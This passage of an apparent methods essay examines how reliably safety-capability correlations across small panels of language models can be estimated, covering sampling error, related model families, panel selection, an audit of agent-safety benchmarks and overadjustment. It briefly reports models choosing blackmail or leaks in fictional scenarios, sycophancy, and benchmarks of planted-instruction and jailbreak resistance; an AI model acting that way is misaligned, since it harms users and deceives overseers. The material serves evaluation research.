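The ECI is a reasonable main covariate for most leading models, provided the safety test is not one of its inputs. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which suit tests in those fields. Analysts should also control for compute, where they know it, and for ability at the test's own task. *PropensityBench*, for example, reports how competently models use its simulated tools. A model that refuses a task can look unable to do it, so task ability needs careful measurement. The Arena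 rating is a useful further check when the safety property is unlikely to affect votes, but a poor one for sycophancy or refusals.

Analyses that control for different measures of capability should use the same set of models. Otherwise, differences in their results may only reflect differences in which models they cover. Ren and colleagues report compute correlations for fewer models than capability correlations, so the two sets are not fully comparable.

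If a model stays above the line under every covariate, the adjusted result is fairly robust. If its residual changes sign, the report should give all the figures and leave the ranking undecided, even when the covariates agree closely in general. Capability measures also disagreed in a different kind of analysis, *Frontier Lag*, which measured how far the models that researchers tested fell short of a stronger model in the same family. The median gap was 12.6 points on the ECI and 112 points on the Arena scale, but zero on a third index, from the company Artificial Analysis, for the papers that index covered. *Frontier Lag* did not identify the reason for the zero.

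## How far correlations from a few dozen models can be trusted

Correlations between safety and capability usually come from small sets of models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, and *PropensityBench* used 12. Even with perfect tests and an agreed measure of capability, a different set of models would have produced somewhat different correlations.

### Sampling error

The standard way to put an interval on a correlation is Fisher's approximation. It converts the correlation *r* into

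*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

For *n* independent models, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). The 95% confidence interval for *z* extends 1.96 standard errors above and below it, and converting both ends back into correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40. A correlation of exactly 0.40 has a *z* of 0.424. With 26 models, the margin on *z* is 1.96/√23, or 0.409, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation from 0.015 to 0.68. A benchmark with a measured correlation of 0.40 could therefore be almost unrelated to capability, or could follow it about as closely as one capability test follows another. If the 26 models amount to only eight independent families, the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.86. Rank correlations are slightly noisier.

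The table applies the same formula to three of the 2024 results.

| Test and its correlation with capability | 26 independent models | Eight independent families |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 | −0.53 to 0.82 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions, −0.37 | −0.66 to 0.02 | −0.85 to 0.45 |

The high correlations are much more reliable than the low ones. TruthfulQA tracks capability even on the pessimistic assumption, though perhaps not very closely. CrowS-Pairs might be independent of capability, but 26 models are too few to establish that. *PropensityBench* claims that propensity is largely decoupled from capability, but a correlation of 0.10 across its twelve models has an interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, which is far too wide to support the claim.

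These intervals matter only for generalising beyond the 26 models tested. The correlation among those 26 is uncertain only because each model's scores are. People who use the correlation to choose research problems are generalising, because they are making a prediction about models that don't exist yet. Adding models narrows the interval only slowly. With 100 independent models, the interval around a correlation of 0.40 would still run from 0.22 to 0.55.

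### Related models

Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent of each other. But developers train several sizes of a model on much the same data, and fine-tuned versions of one base model start from identical parameters. If one company's safety training works unusually well, all its models will probably score above the line together. Ren and colleagues list the capability scores of eight chat models as examples, including three of Meta's Llamas and two models from Mistral.

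*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, other things being equal.

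More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Shared mistakes on exam questions are only indirect evidence about safety scores, but they make it hard to defend treating models as independent.

Survey statisticians express the cost of such overlap as a design effect. For an average taken over a group of *m* related models whose results have a typical correlation of ρ with one another, it is

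design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this to five language models that voted on software packages. ρ was about 0.52, which gives a design effect of 3.1, so the five votes carried about as much information as 1.6 independent votes.

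For a correlation between two scores, ρ is the product of two similarities between models in the same family, one on safety and one on capability. Suppose 26 models fall into eight families of equal size and both similarities are 0.7. The design effect is then 1 + 2.25 × 0.49, or 2.1, which leaves about twelve effective models. The interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from −0.21 to 0.79. In the extreme case, where models in the same family score identically on both measures, there are only eight effective models.

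Company names aren't always enough to tell which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared models' internal parameters and found that Miqu 70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. This comparison isn't possible for closed models, but in *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) needed only the models' outputs. They had 111 open and 45 closed models continue the same short texts and built family trees from the similarity of the continuations. The trees mostly matched the true relationships where these were known.

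### Narrow ranges and outliers

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ in capability. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation *r* with capability in a broad panel, and a second panel follows the same line with the same scatter around it, but its capability scores are only *k* times as spread out. The correlation in the second panel is

*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

On the same benchmark, an *r* of 0.80 falls to 0.55 if the spread is halved and to 0.32 if the spread is cut to a quarter.

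*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in a comparison of more than 40 benchmarks. Benchmarks agreed less on models of adjacent rank than on models drawn at random, especially in small sets. Correlations also varied more in small sets, with a standard deviation that approached 0.25 in the smallest ones. Agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. Epoch AI's matrix of benchmark correlations has a median of 0.73 and requires only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. The median covers many pairs, but a correlation of 0.73 for a single pair with five models has a confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.98.

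One unusual model can also create a correlation. Suppose nine models show no relationship between safety and capability, and a tenth scores five standard deviations below their average on both. The Pearson correlation for the ten is 0.71. The Spearman correlation is only 0.27, because it uses ranks, which record that the tenth model is last but not how far behind it is. Using ranks reduces the effect of an outlier but does not remove it, and it does not help if one developer contributes several similar outliers.

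### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues' July 2026 audit of agent benchmarks provides the fullest evidence on how unstable these correlations are. They started with 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. The first four tests in the table are the audited benchmarks, and the last three are outside criteria they used to check what the benchmarks predict.

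| Test | What a good score means | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Recognises which records of agents' actions are unsafe | 571 records | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Resists instructions planted in the results of tools | 300 cases | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Completes little of a harmful task | 44 tasks | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Resists planted instructions while doing office tasks | 100 cases | 5 |
| τ²-bench | Succeeds at simulated retail service | 40 tasks | 20 |
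| Misalignment | Avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | 100 decisions | 21 |
| Jailbreak | Withholds help with forbidden requests in three disguises | 50 prompts | 22 |

They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest set, running both themselves under the same procedure. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

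When the panel had seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off. Models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. At 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Sampling error alone could explain the change, since the confidence interval for −0.64 with seven models runs from about −0.94 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models and found a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction in a quarter of them, which is about as often as two unrelated rankings of seven items would produce one.

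A second reversal is harder to explain by sampling error. The ability to recognise harmless records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models, but at 0.16 among 20 models, far below the simple interval for the earlier figure (0.43 to 0.97). That interval assumes a random sample of independent models, but the first nine were not randomly chosen or independent. People also tend to notice correlations that chance has exaggerated, and these usually shrink as more data arrive.

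These reversals reflect a shortage of models, and adding more questions would have done little to prevent them. On every test with enough questions to check, two random halves ranked the models almost identically.

### Capability and misalignment in a larger panel

In the original panel of 21 models, more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks, and the correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.44. Wang and colleagues then expanded the panel in two stages. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 added models with usable results, and −0.16 across all 40.

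The data also don't establish that the relationship has disappeared in newer models. The 95% interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. Before the second stage, the researchers predicted a pooled correlation between −0.20 and +0.25. The result fell within that range, although its interval still included the original −0.44. Sets of 21 models with the original mix of developers had a median correlation of −0.17, so a different mix of developers does not by itself explain the change.

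The difference between two correlations was steadier. In the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with retail task success and −0.41 with misalignment safety, and the difference stayed close to 1 whichever developer's models Wang and colleagues left out. Comparing two correlations within one panel avoids some of the problems of comparing different panels, but the researchers did not repeat the retail tests on the added models.

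### The adjusted results

The strongest adjusted result was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when developers were resampled. Much of this correlation may arise because the two tests measure overlapping things. When the researchers showed seven language models neutral descriptions of the tests, all seven put these two in the same category.

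The result also depends on which models could complete AgentHarm. Two models with jailbreak scores had no usable AgentHarm result. When Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores the two might have received, the adjusted correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would have run from −0.22 to +0.90.

The lack of any significant adjusted correlation with task success says little about whether a relationship exists. With 18 models, the smallest correlation that a study has an 80% chance of detecting follows from

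*z* = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(18 − 3) = 0.72

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. Wang and colleagues report the same figure. They estimate that they had only a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. For AgentHarm and task success, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23, which leaves room for a strong negative relationship. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the usual reliability would take about 85 independent models.

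*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), an earlier study, has the same problem. It compared twelve models on four benchmarks, including three of those in the audit, and found almost no overall agreement between the benchmarks (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper interprets this as consistent with safety having independent dimensions. But ten of the twelve models had the same InjecAgent score, because none of the attacks on them succeeded, so InjecAgent's ranking of the models could hardly agree with any other benchmark's. No pair of benchmarks had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests.

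### Differences within and between developers

A correlation across all models mixes differences between developers with differences between models from the same developer. The expanded panel had at least four models from each of six developers, enough to calculate the correlation between capability and safety separately for each developer.

| Developer | Models | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
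|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

Wang and colleagues describe the averages as near zero, which is more accurate for misalignment than for jailbreaks. In both columns, the average combines large positive and large negative values. Each developer's figure is based on too few models to read much into. Even Mistral's perfect −1.00 would occur one time in 24 if its four models were ranked at random.

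The differences between developers are more informative. Three models with similar capability had misalignment safety scores of 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek V3). After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, developers still differed considerably on both outcomes, whichever developer was left out of the analysis. Safety training could explain this, as could skills that MMLU and GPQA do not measure. The researchers make no causal claim.

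The audit has other limits. Its five authors are independent researchers who planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one. They wrote down their predictions beforehand, but no outside record confirms the dates, so they call the whole analysis exploratory. They ran each model only once on each test, through services that could change the model version. These limits apply to the reversals too, but readers can accept the reversals with less trust in the authors, since those results mainly show that the study's own early findings did not last.

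### Choosing a panel to get a low correlation

Correlations this unstable can be manipulated. A reader of the post by adamk and colleagues warned that someone who wants a new safety benchmark to look independent of capability could add models with special safety training. In the earlier five-model example, the rank correlation between safety and capability is 0.90. Adding just two weak models that refuse almost everything, one with a capability of 1.5 and a safety score of 85 and the other with 2.5 and 80, lowers the correlation to 0.18.

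Testing only leading models has a similar effect because it narrows the range. By the formula above, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.80 across the whole field could easily fall below the 0.40 threshold among a few close competitors. This can happen without dishonesty, since benchmark designers naturally want to test the newest models. A critic can make the same benchmark look like a capability test by adding very old or very small models.

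A benchmark designer can also run many models and report only some. There are 31,824 ways to choose seven models out of 18, and in the audit about a quarter of such sets showed a sizeable correlation even though the full panel showed almost none. Selective reporting can hide a real correlation just as effectively. Readers can't detect either problem from the published correlation, so they need to know how and when the designer chose the panel.

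### Better panels and intervals

The simplest improvement is to have the bootstrap resample developers instead of models, so that all of a developer's models enter or leave the panel together. With eight developers there are only 6,435 possible combinations, few enough to compute them all, as Wang and colleagues did. The resulting interval is still rough because eight developers is a small sample.

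To stop large model families from dominating, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) refitted its trend 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per family from each release period. This tests whether the result depends on which model represents a family, but not how it would change with different families, so a narrow range of results could give false confidence.

It is also useful to recompute the correlations with one developer's models left out at a time. In the audit, the correlation between R-Judge balanced accuracy and MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer was left out. The correlation behind the supposed trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Yax and colleagues applied the same idea to prediction, fitting their equation to all model families but one and testing it on the family left out.

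A multilevel model builds the relationships into the equation itself. For model *i* from developer *j*, it can be written as

S*ᵢⱼ* = *a* + *b*C*ᵢⱼ* + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *u*ⱼ is a shift in safety shared by all of that developer's models. The equation estimates these shifts jointly and pulls the estimate for a developer with few models towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used partial pooling to analyse 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, where many combinations had little data.

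Such models can also separate the correlation between families from the correlation within them, but they can't add information that the panel lacks. Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examined whether the position of affixes correlates with the position of words such as "in" or "under". The interval for the correlation was 0.49 to 0.86 between language families but −0.67 to 0.98 within them, which is so wide that it gives almost no information.

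When a panel has very few independent groups, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating comparisons as descriptions of only the models tested. An interval that accounts for the grouping will often be too wide to support a broader claim anyway. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, compared nine pairs of older and newer models to see whether the newer ones had gained more on tasks that had been public for longer. Because the pairs came from only four families, it averaged within each family and treated the four averages as its data. The estimated difference was −1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −6.9 to +5.0.

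Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range, and reporting separate results for narrower ranges. Ten is a low minimum for judging independence from capability, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from −0.31 to 0.82 even if none of the ten models were related. It would help more if benchmark designers agreed, before seeing any safety scores, on a fixed panel with only a few models from each of many developers. Differences between benchmarks could then not come from testing different models.

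A fixed panel will go out of date, so its maintainers would need to add new models in batches, under rules set before testing. They should report each batch separately as well as the pooled result, because many old models could otherwise hide a change in the new ones for years.

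## When adjusting for capability removes real safety gains

A larger panel of models would make the correlation between safety and capability more precise, but it would not show why the two rise together. If greater capability makes models safer, subtracting the safety score that capability predicts removes a real improvement. If developers instead do more safety work on their more capable models, the subtraction removes the effect of that work. Safety work can also distort the adjusted score by changing capability.

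### Mediators and confounders

Researchers often draw explanations like these as causal diagrams. An arrow from capability to safety means that making a model more capable, while changing nothing else, would also change its safety. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) uses such diagrams to show when adjusting for one variable changes the relationship between two others.

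| Diagram | Example | Role of capability |
|---|---|---|
| More training → capability → safety | With more training text, a model learns more facts and repeats fewer false beliefs | Mediator |
| Bigger budget → capability, and bigger budget → safety | A rich developer trains larger models and also pays for more safety work | No effect on safety |
| Safety training → safety, and safety training → capability | Training a model to resist jailbreaks makes it worse at mathematics | Side effect of safety training |

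A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. When more training text makes a model safer by making it more knowledgeable, capability is the mediator. A confounder is a common cause of two measures. It makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In the table, the developer's budget is a confounder. All three diagrams can apply to the same models at once.

### Total and direct effects

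Suppose a developer trains a model on new data that raise its capability by 2 points, and each point of capability adds 8 points of safety. The data also contain many examples of careful answers, which add 3 points of safety regardless of the model's capability. The total effect of the data on safety includes both routes, so it is 2 × 8 + 3 = 19 points. The direct effect excludes the route through capability, the mediator, so it is 3 points.

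Subtracting the safety that capability predicts isolates the direct effect only if the slope of the fitted line equals the true effect of capability on safety, which is 8 here. This requires that capability and safety have no common cause omitted from the analysis, that capability has the same effect on safety for every model in the panel, and that the tests measure capability without error. The first condition is hard to believe when the panel contains models from many companies.

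Even a perfect estimate of the direct effect may be the wrong figure for a decision. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) measured how several interventions changed the safety of teams of AI agents across 1,079 runs. A safety document raised the safety score by 0.053, and the gain was the same after controlling for whether any agent tested the work, discovered harm or attempted a fix. Designating a safety lead raised the score by 0.015, but this gain disappeared after controlling for testing alone. The gain is small and not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the lead probably helped by getting the team to test more. Someone deciding whether to appoint a lead would want to know the gain before adjustment, because the extra testing is part of what the lead achieves.

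### Two explanations for the same scores

Suppose that five models have these scores, where a safety score of 48 means that the model fails 52% of the safety test.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Failures | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 52% | 48 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 | 44% | 56 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | 36% | 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 72 | 28% | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 0 |

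One explanation is that capability causes safety, and safety is exactly 40 + 8C. As capability rises from 1 to 5, failures fall from 52% to 20%. This is a large and real improvement for anyone who uses the models, but every residual is zero. Someone who looked only at adjusted scores would conclude that the five models are equally safe.

The other explanation is that capability has no effect on safety. Each newer model is more capable than the last, and its developer has also put one more unit of safety work into it. Safety is then 40 + 8W, where W is the amount of safety work, and W equals C in every model. The scores are the same as under the first explanation, so the residuals are again all zero. The regression attributes the whole improvement to capability, even though it came entirely from the developers' safety work.

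Both explanations are special cases of one equation:

S = 40 + *b*C + *d*W

where *b* is the effect of capability and *d* the effect of safety work. An analyst who knows only C and S and fits the usual line will get

fitted slope = *b* + *d* × cov(W, C) / var(C)

In the example, the fraction is 1, so the slope is *b* + *d*. The slope is 8 if *b* is 8 and *d* is 0, if *b* is 0 and *d* is 8, or if both are 4. More models of the same kind would not show which of these is true, because they would fall on the same line in every case.

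An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by testing a model with a capability of 5 and only one unit of safety work. The model would score 80 if capability causes safety and 48 if safety work does. Comparisons between versions of one model come close to this experiment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) made such a comparison and found that capability loss explained only a small part of the changes in behaviour after fine-tuning.

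In practice, safety work will not match capability perfectly, so some of it will show up in the residuals. In the equation above, a model's residual is

*e* = *d* × (W − the amount of safety work that its capability predicts)

A residual can therefore show unusual safety work, but not work that is typical of models at that level of capability. Suppose that only safety work matters and that model 4's developer did six units of it instead of four. The model's safety score rises from 72 to 88, and its residual becomes +11.2. Safety work contributed 48 points in total, 16 of them from the two extra units. The residual is less than 16 because model 4's higher score also raises the fitted line. Model 5 now has a residual of −6.4, although its developer did five units, one more than model 4's developer had originally done.

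### Release dates and budgets

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post by adamk and colleagues suggested that release date may be a confounder, because newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety work. The reader also gave the example of unlearning, a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. If developers start using it in future models, safety scores on tests of hazardous knowledge will begin to rise with capability instead of falling. Adjusting for capability would then hide the improvement from unlearning.

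*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares AI prices after adjusting for quality, found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Release date is a proxy for whatever changed over time, including training data, hardware and methods of safety training. Model size is another possible common cause of capability and safety. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the capability scores researchers extract from benchmark results are often little more than a measure of size. Larger models come disproportionately from developers with more money, who may also spend more on safety.

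Release date is hard to separate from capability, which limits the obvious remedy of adding it to the regression. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date explained about half of the variation in the main capability factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain, with an interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Adjusting for compute as well gave a smaller drop of 9.3 points, probably because later models are also larger. A safety regression with capability, date and compute would have the same overlap, usually with far fewer models.

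In reply to the objection, adamk called the correlations a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist with scale. He said they are best calculated within one class of model. An earlier draft of the paper had emphasized these classes more. The class could matter if, for example, training on human preferences tied truthfulness to capability in chat models but not in base models. He and his co-authors found a smaller and less consistent difference between chat and base models than they had expected.

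Comparing models within one class helps because they have had similar kinds of safety training, but they may have had different amounts of it. If all five models in the example belonged to one class, and each newer model had more of the same training than the last, it would still be impossible to tell the two explanations apart.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences in budget and company policy, but in the audit by Wang and colleagues these comparisons gave opposite results at different companies. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers had an effect size of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks, where 1 would mean that the developer accounts for all of the remaining variation in ranks. Adjusted scores can evidently detect large differences between companies, but they would miss any safety practice that all the companies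 had adopted as their models improved.

### When safety training changes capability

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) measures the side effects of training models to resist jailbreaks. One method, BCT, reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. The paper's new method preserved much more of the model's capability.

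Safety training that makes a model less capable can raise its adjusted safety score. Suppose the fitted line predicts 8 more points of safety for each point of capability, and training lowers a model's capability by 3 points without changing its safety score. The predicted safety score falls by 24 points, so the residual, which is the adjusted score, rises by 24. Adjustment can also hide a real safety gain when training makes a model both more capable and safer. A method that adds one point of capability and 8 points of safety leaves the residual unchanged.

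Comparing trained and untrained models of equal capability can also be misleading. Suppose that jailbreak training has no effect on safety and lowers capability by one point, and that more capable base models are also safer. A trained model with a capability of 3 must have started from a base model at 4, while an untrained one started at 3. If each point of base capability adds 10 points of safety, the trained model will score 10 points higher on safety. The training looks effective because the trained model started from a better base model.

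Statisticians have known about this problem for decades, and epidemiologists call one form of it overadjustment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) demonstrates it with an experiment on 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a randomly chosen group also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Learning this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far each person's politics seemed to be from the judge's, the effect shrank to 0.057 and was no longer statistically significant.

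However, participants judged their distance from the judge after reading about Trump, and the endorsement made her seem more conservative. Among people who felt close to her, those who had read about the endorsement were therefore more conservative to begin with than those who had not. The endorsement even seemed to increase her support by 0.257 in this group, while it seemed to reduce support by 0.460 among people who felt further away. Randomisation had made readers and non-readers of the endorsement comparable, but sorting them by perceived distance, which the endorsement had changed, made them different again.

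Montgomery and his co-authors found the same kind of mistake in 35 of 75 political science experiments published between 2012 and 2014. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and tests on the data cannot rule it out. For instance, showing that safety training left average capability unchanged would not be enough, because the training might have raised capability in some models and lowered it in others.

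One recommendation is to control only for things measured before the treatment. For a language model, this would mean the capability of the base model before safety training. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) discusses a drawback of this approach in surveys, where early questions can influence how people respond later. Evaluators of language models don't have this problem, because they can test a base model without changing its parameters. But outsiders often have access only to the finished model.

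In that situation, adjusting for the finished model's capability may still be better than not adjusting. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, describes two circumstances in which a measure taken after treatment can be useful. It may stand in for a missing earlier measure, as test scores from the second year of high school can stand in for scores from before high school. It can also be useful when two groups differ widely on something that the treatment was not expected to change much, which suggests that they already differed before treatment.

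Both may well apply to language models. A finished model's capability is highly informative about its base model, and jailbreak training does not normally explain why one model is far more capable than another. Rosenbaum also recommends checking how the conclusions change under plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on the later measure. With a slope of 8, the residual falls by 8 points for each point of capability that safety training is assumed to have removed.

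### "It will come anyway"

Defenders of adjustment can accept much of this and still argue that safety gains that come with capability deserve little attention. Ren and colleagues hold this view and expect the problems these gains address to shrink as models improve. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build more capable models, so safety researchers would add little by working on capability too.

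This argument holds whether or not capability causes safety. A textbook chapter, *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, distinguishes using a regression to predict an outcome from using it to estimate what would happen after an intervention. A funder deciding what to fund next may need only the prediction. If each new generation of models is more capable and also gets more routine safety training, safety will improve whichever of the two is responsible, and extra money may do more good elsewhere.

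Ren and colleagues also appeal to the "bitter lesson" from the history of AI research, which is that as computing power grows, methods that work well with a fixed amount of it tend to lose out to methods that make good use of more. Safety researchers who patch the weaknesses of today's models may therefore see their work overtaken. Adamk and his co-authors add a reason for urgency. If AI systems take over much of AI research and progress becomes very fast, there may be little compute set aside for safety, and it would be a mistake to spend it on making models more intelligent while calling the work safety research.

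Anyone who credits capability with reducing false answers should also count the dangers it brings, such as greater knowledge of biological weapons. Ren and colleagues therefore reject the idea that growing capability makes AI safer overall, even though it improves some safety properties.

Newer results also support the view that greater capability alone will not fix some safety problems. In *HEARSAYBENCH*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on harm avoidance. GPT-6.1 Sol led all models on capability by 0.54, yet it scored barely higher on harm avoidance than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 lower. If this pattern continues, money is better spent on harm avoidance than on factual accuracy.

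The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the safety gains will come anyway. If capability causes safety, they will come even if a funder stops paying for safety work, but if safety work causes it, they will come only as long as someone keeps doing that work. In the example with five models, a developer who cut safety work back to one unit because of the perfect correlation would release a model with a 52% failure rate instead of 20%, so acting on the prediction would make it wrong.

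Sycophancy is an example of this uncertainty. In 2024, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Adamk and his co-authors thought it reasonable to predict that this trend would reverse, as the trend for truthfulness had. The leading models' low sycophancy in *CheatBench* fits that prediction. A funder deciding whether sycophancy still needs attention would want to know whether the models flatter less because they are more capable or because their developers trained them not to.

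### Methods that tie safety to capability

Adjusted scores would also fail to reward training techniques that make safety improve along with capability. Finding such techniques is the ideal in the LessWrong post. Ren and colleagues likewise write that people should judge a new safety technique partly by how closely it ties safety scores to scale.

Suppose that five models have capabilities from 1 to 5 and all score 40 on safety. A researcher then invents a method that adds 8 points of safety for each point of capability. The developer of model 3 uses it first, raising that model's score to 64. The fitted line stays flat but rises to 44.8, so model 3 has a residual of +19.2 and the others have −4.8 each. After the other developers adopt the method, the scores are 48, 56, 64, 72 and 80, and every residual is zero. The average failure rate has fallen from 60% to 36%, but the residuals no longer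 show any of this improvement.

Ren and colleagues could reply that the adjustment should work this way. They say that once a widely adopted technique has tied robustness to capability, researchers can turn to other problems. Crediting early adopters encourages people to develop such methods, and a problem that everyone has solved needs no further reward. The adjusted score would also penalize a developer that later abandoned the method. If model 5 went back to a score of 40, its residual would be −16.

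But if all five developers abandoned the method, every residual would again be zero, even though the average failure rate would return to 60%. Adjusted scores for the current panel are the same whether every developer uses a good safety method or none does. This matters if the method is expensive and developers watch what their competitors spend.

An analyst can avoid the problem by keeping the baseline from before the method existed. Against the old flat line at 40, the five models have residuals of +8 to +40, and these don't shrink as more developers adopt the method. But the residuals also include the effects of anything else that has changed since then, and the old line may be a poor predictor of scores for models far more capable than the ones it was fitted to.

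### Which questions an adjusted score can answer

An adjusted score is the wrong measure for a company choosing a model to deploy. In the example with identical residuals, a company relying only on adjusted scores would have no reason to prefer the model that fails 20% of the time to the one that fails 52% of the time.

For a regulator comparing developers, the adjusted score is more useful than the raw safety score but easy to misread. It estimates how much safer a model is than others of similar capability, not how much safety work its developer did. A developer could score zero after doing no safety work, or after doing a great deal while every competitor did the same. A high adjusted score may also mean that safety training lowered the model's capability, so the regulator needs to see the original safety and capability scores too.

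A funder choosing research problems can learn more from the fitted line than from any model's residual, because the line gives a reasonable first guess about which problems will shrink as models become more capable. Before cutting a problem's funding on this basis, the funder should find out whether the scores would keep rising if developers stopped working on that problem.

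## What adjusted scores have done in schools, hospitals and finance

Regulators and investors have ranked people and institutions by residuals for decades, usually with far more data than AI evaluators have. School districts rate teachers by how far their pupils exceed predicted test scores. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, penalises hospitals whose patients are readmitted more often than expected. Investors judge fund managers by their returns beyond what market risk predicts. The researchers who developed and criticised these measures were not writing about AI, so the parallels with safety scores below are illustrations, not their findings.

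### Teachers

A value-added model predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores and background, and credits the teacher with the rest. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, write a pupil's score as

score = β*X* + μ + θ + ε

where *X* stands for the pupil's earlier scores and other characteristics, μ is the teacher's effect, θ is anything that affected the whole class that year, and ε is everything particular to the pupil. Subtracting β*X* and averaging over the class leaves the teacher's effect plus noise. The model then pulls this average towards zero, by more if the noise is large. In the simplest case, where a teacher's effect stays constant over time,

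value-added = average residual × V(μ) / (V(μ) + V(noise))

where V is the variance across teachers. If the noise varies as much as teachers' true effects, a teacher gets credit for half of the average residual. AI evaluators rarely shrink residuals in this way, although a residual from a short safety test can also be mostly noise.

Chetty and colleagues used more than 18 million test results from 2.5 million pupils in New York City. They defined forecast bias as 1 − λ, where λ is the true gain in test scores from randomly assigning pupils to a teacher rated one unit higher. If λ is 0.8, a teacher rated ten points higher raises scores by only eight points, and the forecast bias is 20%.

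The pupils had not been randomly assigned to teachers, so the researchers used staff changes to test the ratings. When a teacher rated in the top 5% joined a grade, average scores in that grade rose by 0.042 standard deviations, while the same pupils' scores from the year before changed by only 0.008. Across all staff changes, scores rose by 0.974 units for each unit the ratings predicted, a forecast bias of 2.6% with a 95% upper limit of 9.1%. Leaving parents' income and other details from tax records out of the ratings could account for a bias of at most 0.3%.

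The same test showed which adjustments mattered.

| What the ratings adjusted for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores, demographics, class and school averages | 2.6% |
| The pupil's own earlier scores in mathematics and English | 4.8% |
| The pupil's own earlier scores in the same subject | 10.2% |
| Everything in the full model except earlier scores | 45.4% |
| Only year and grade | Nearly 66% |

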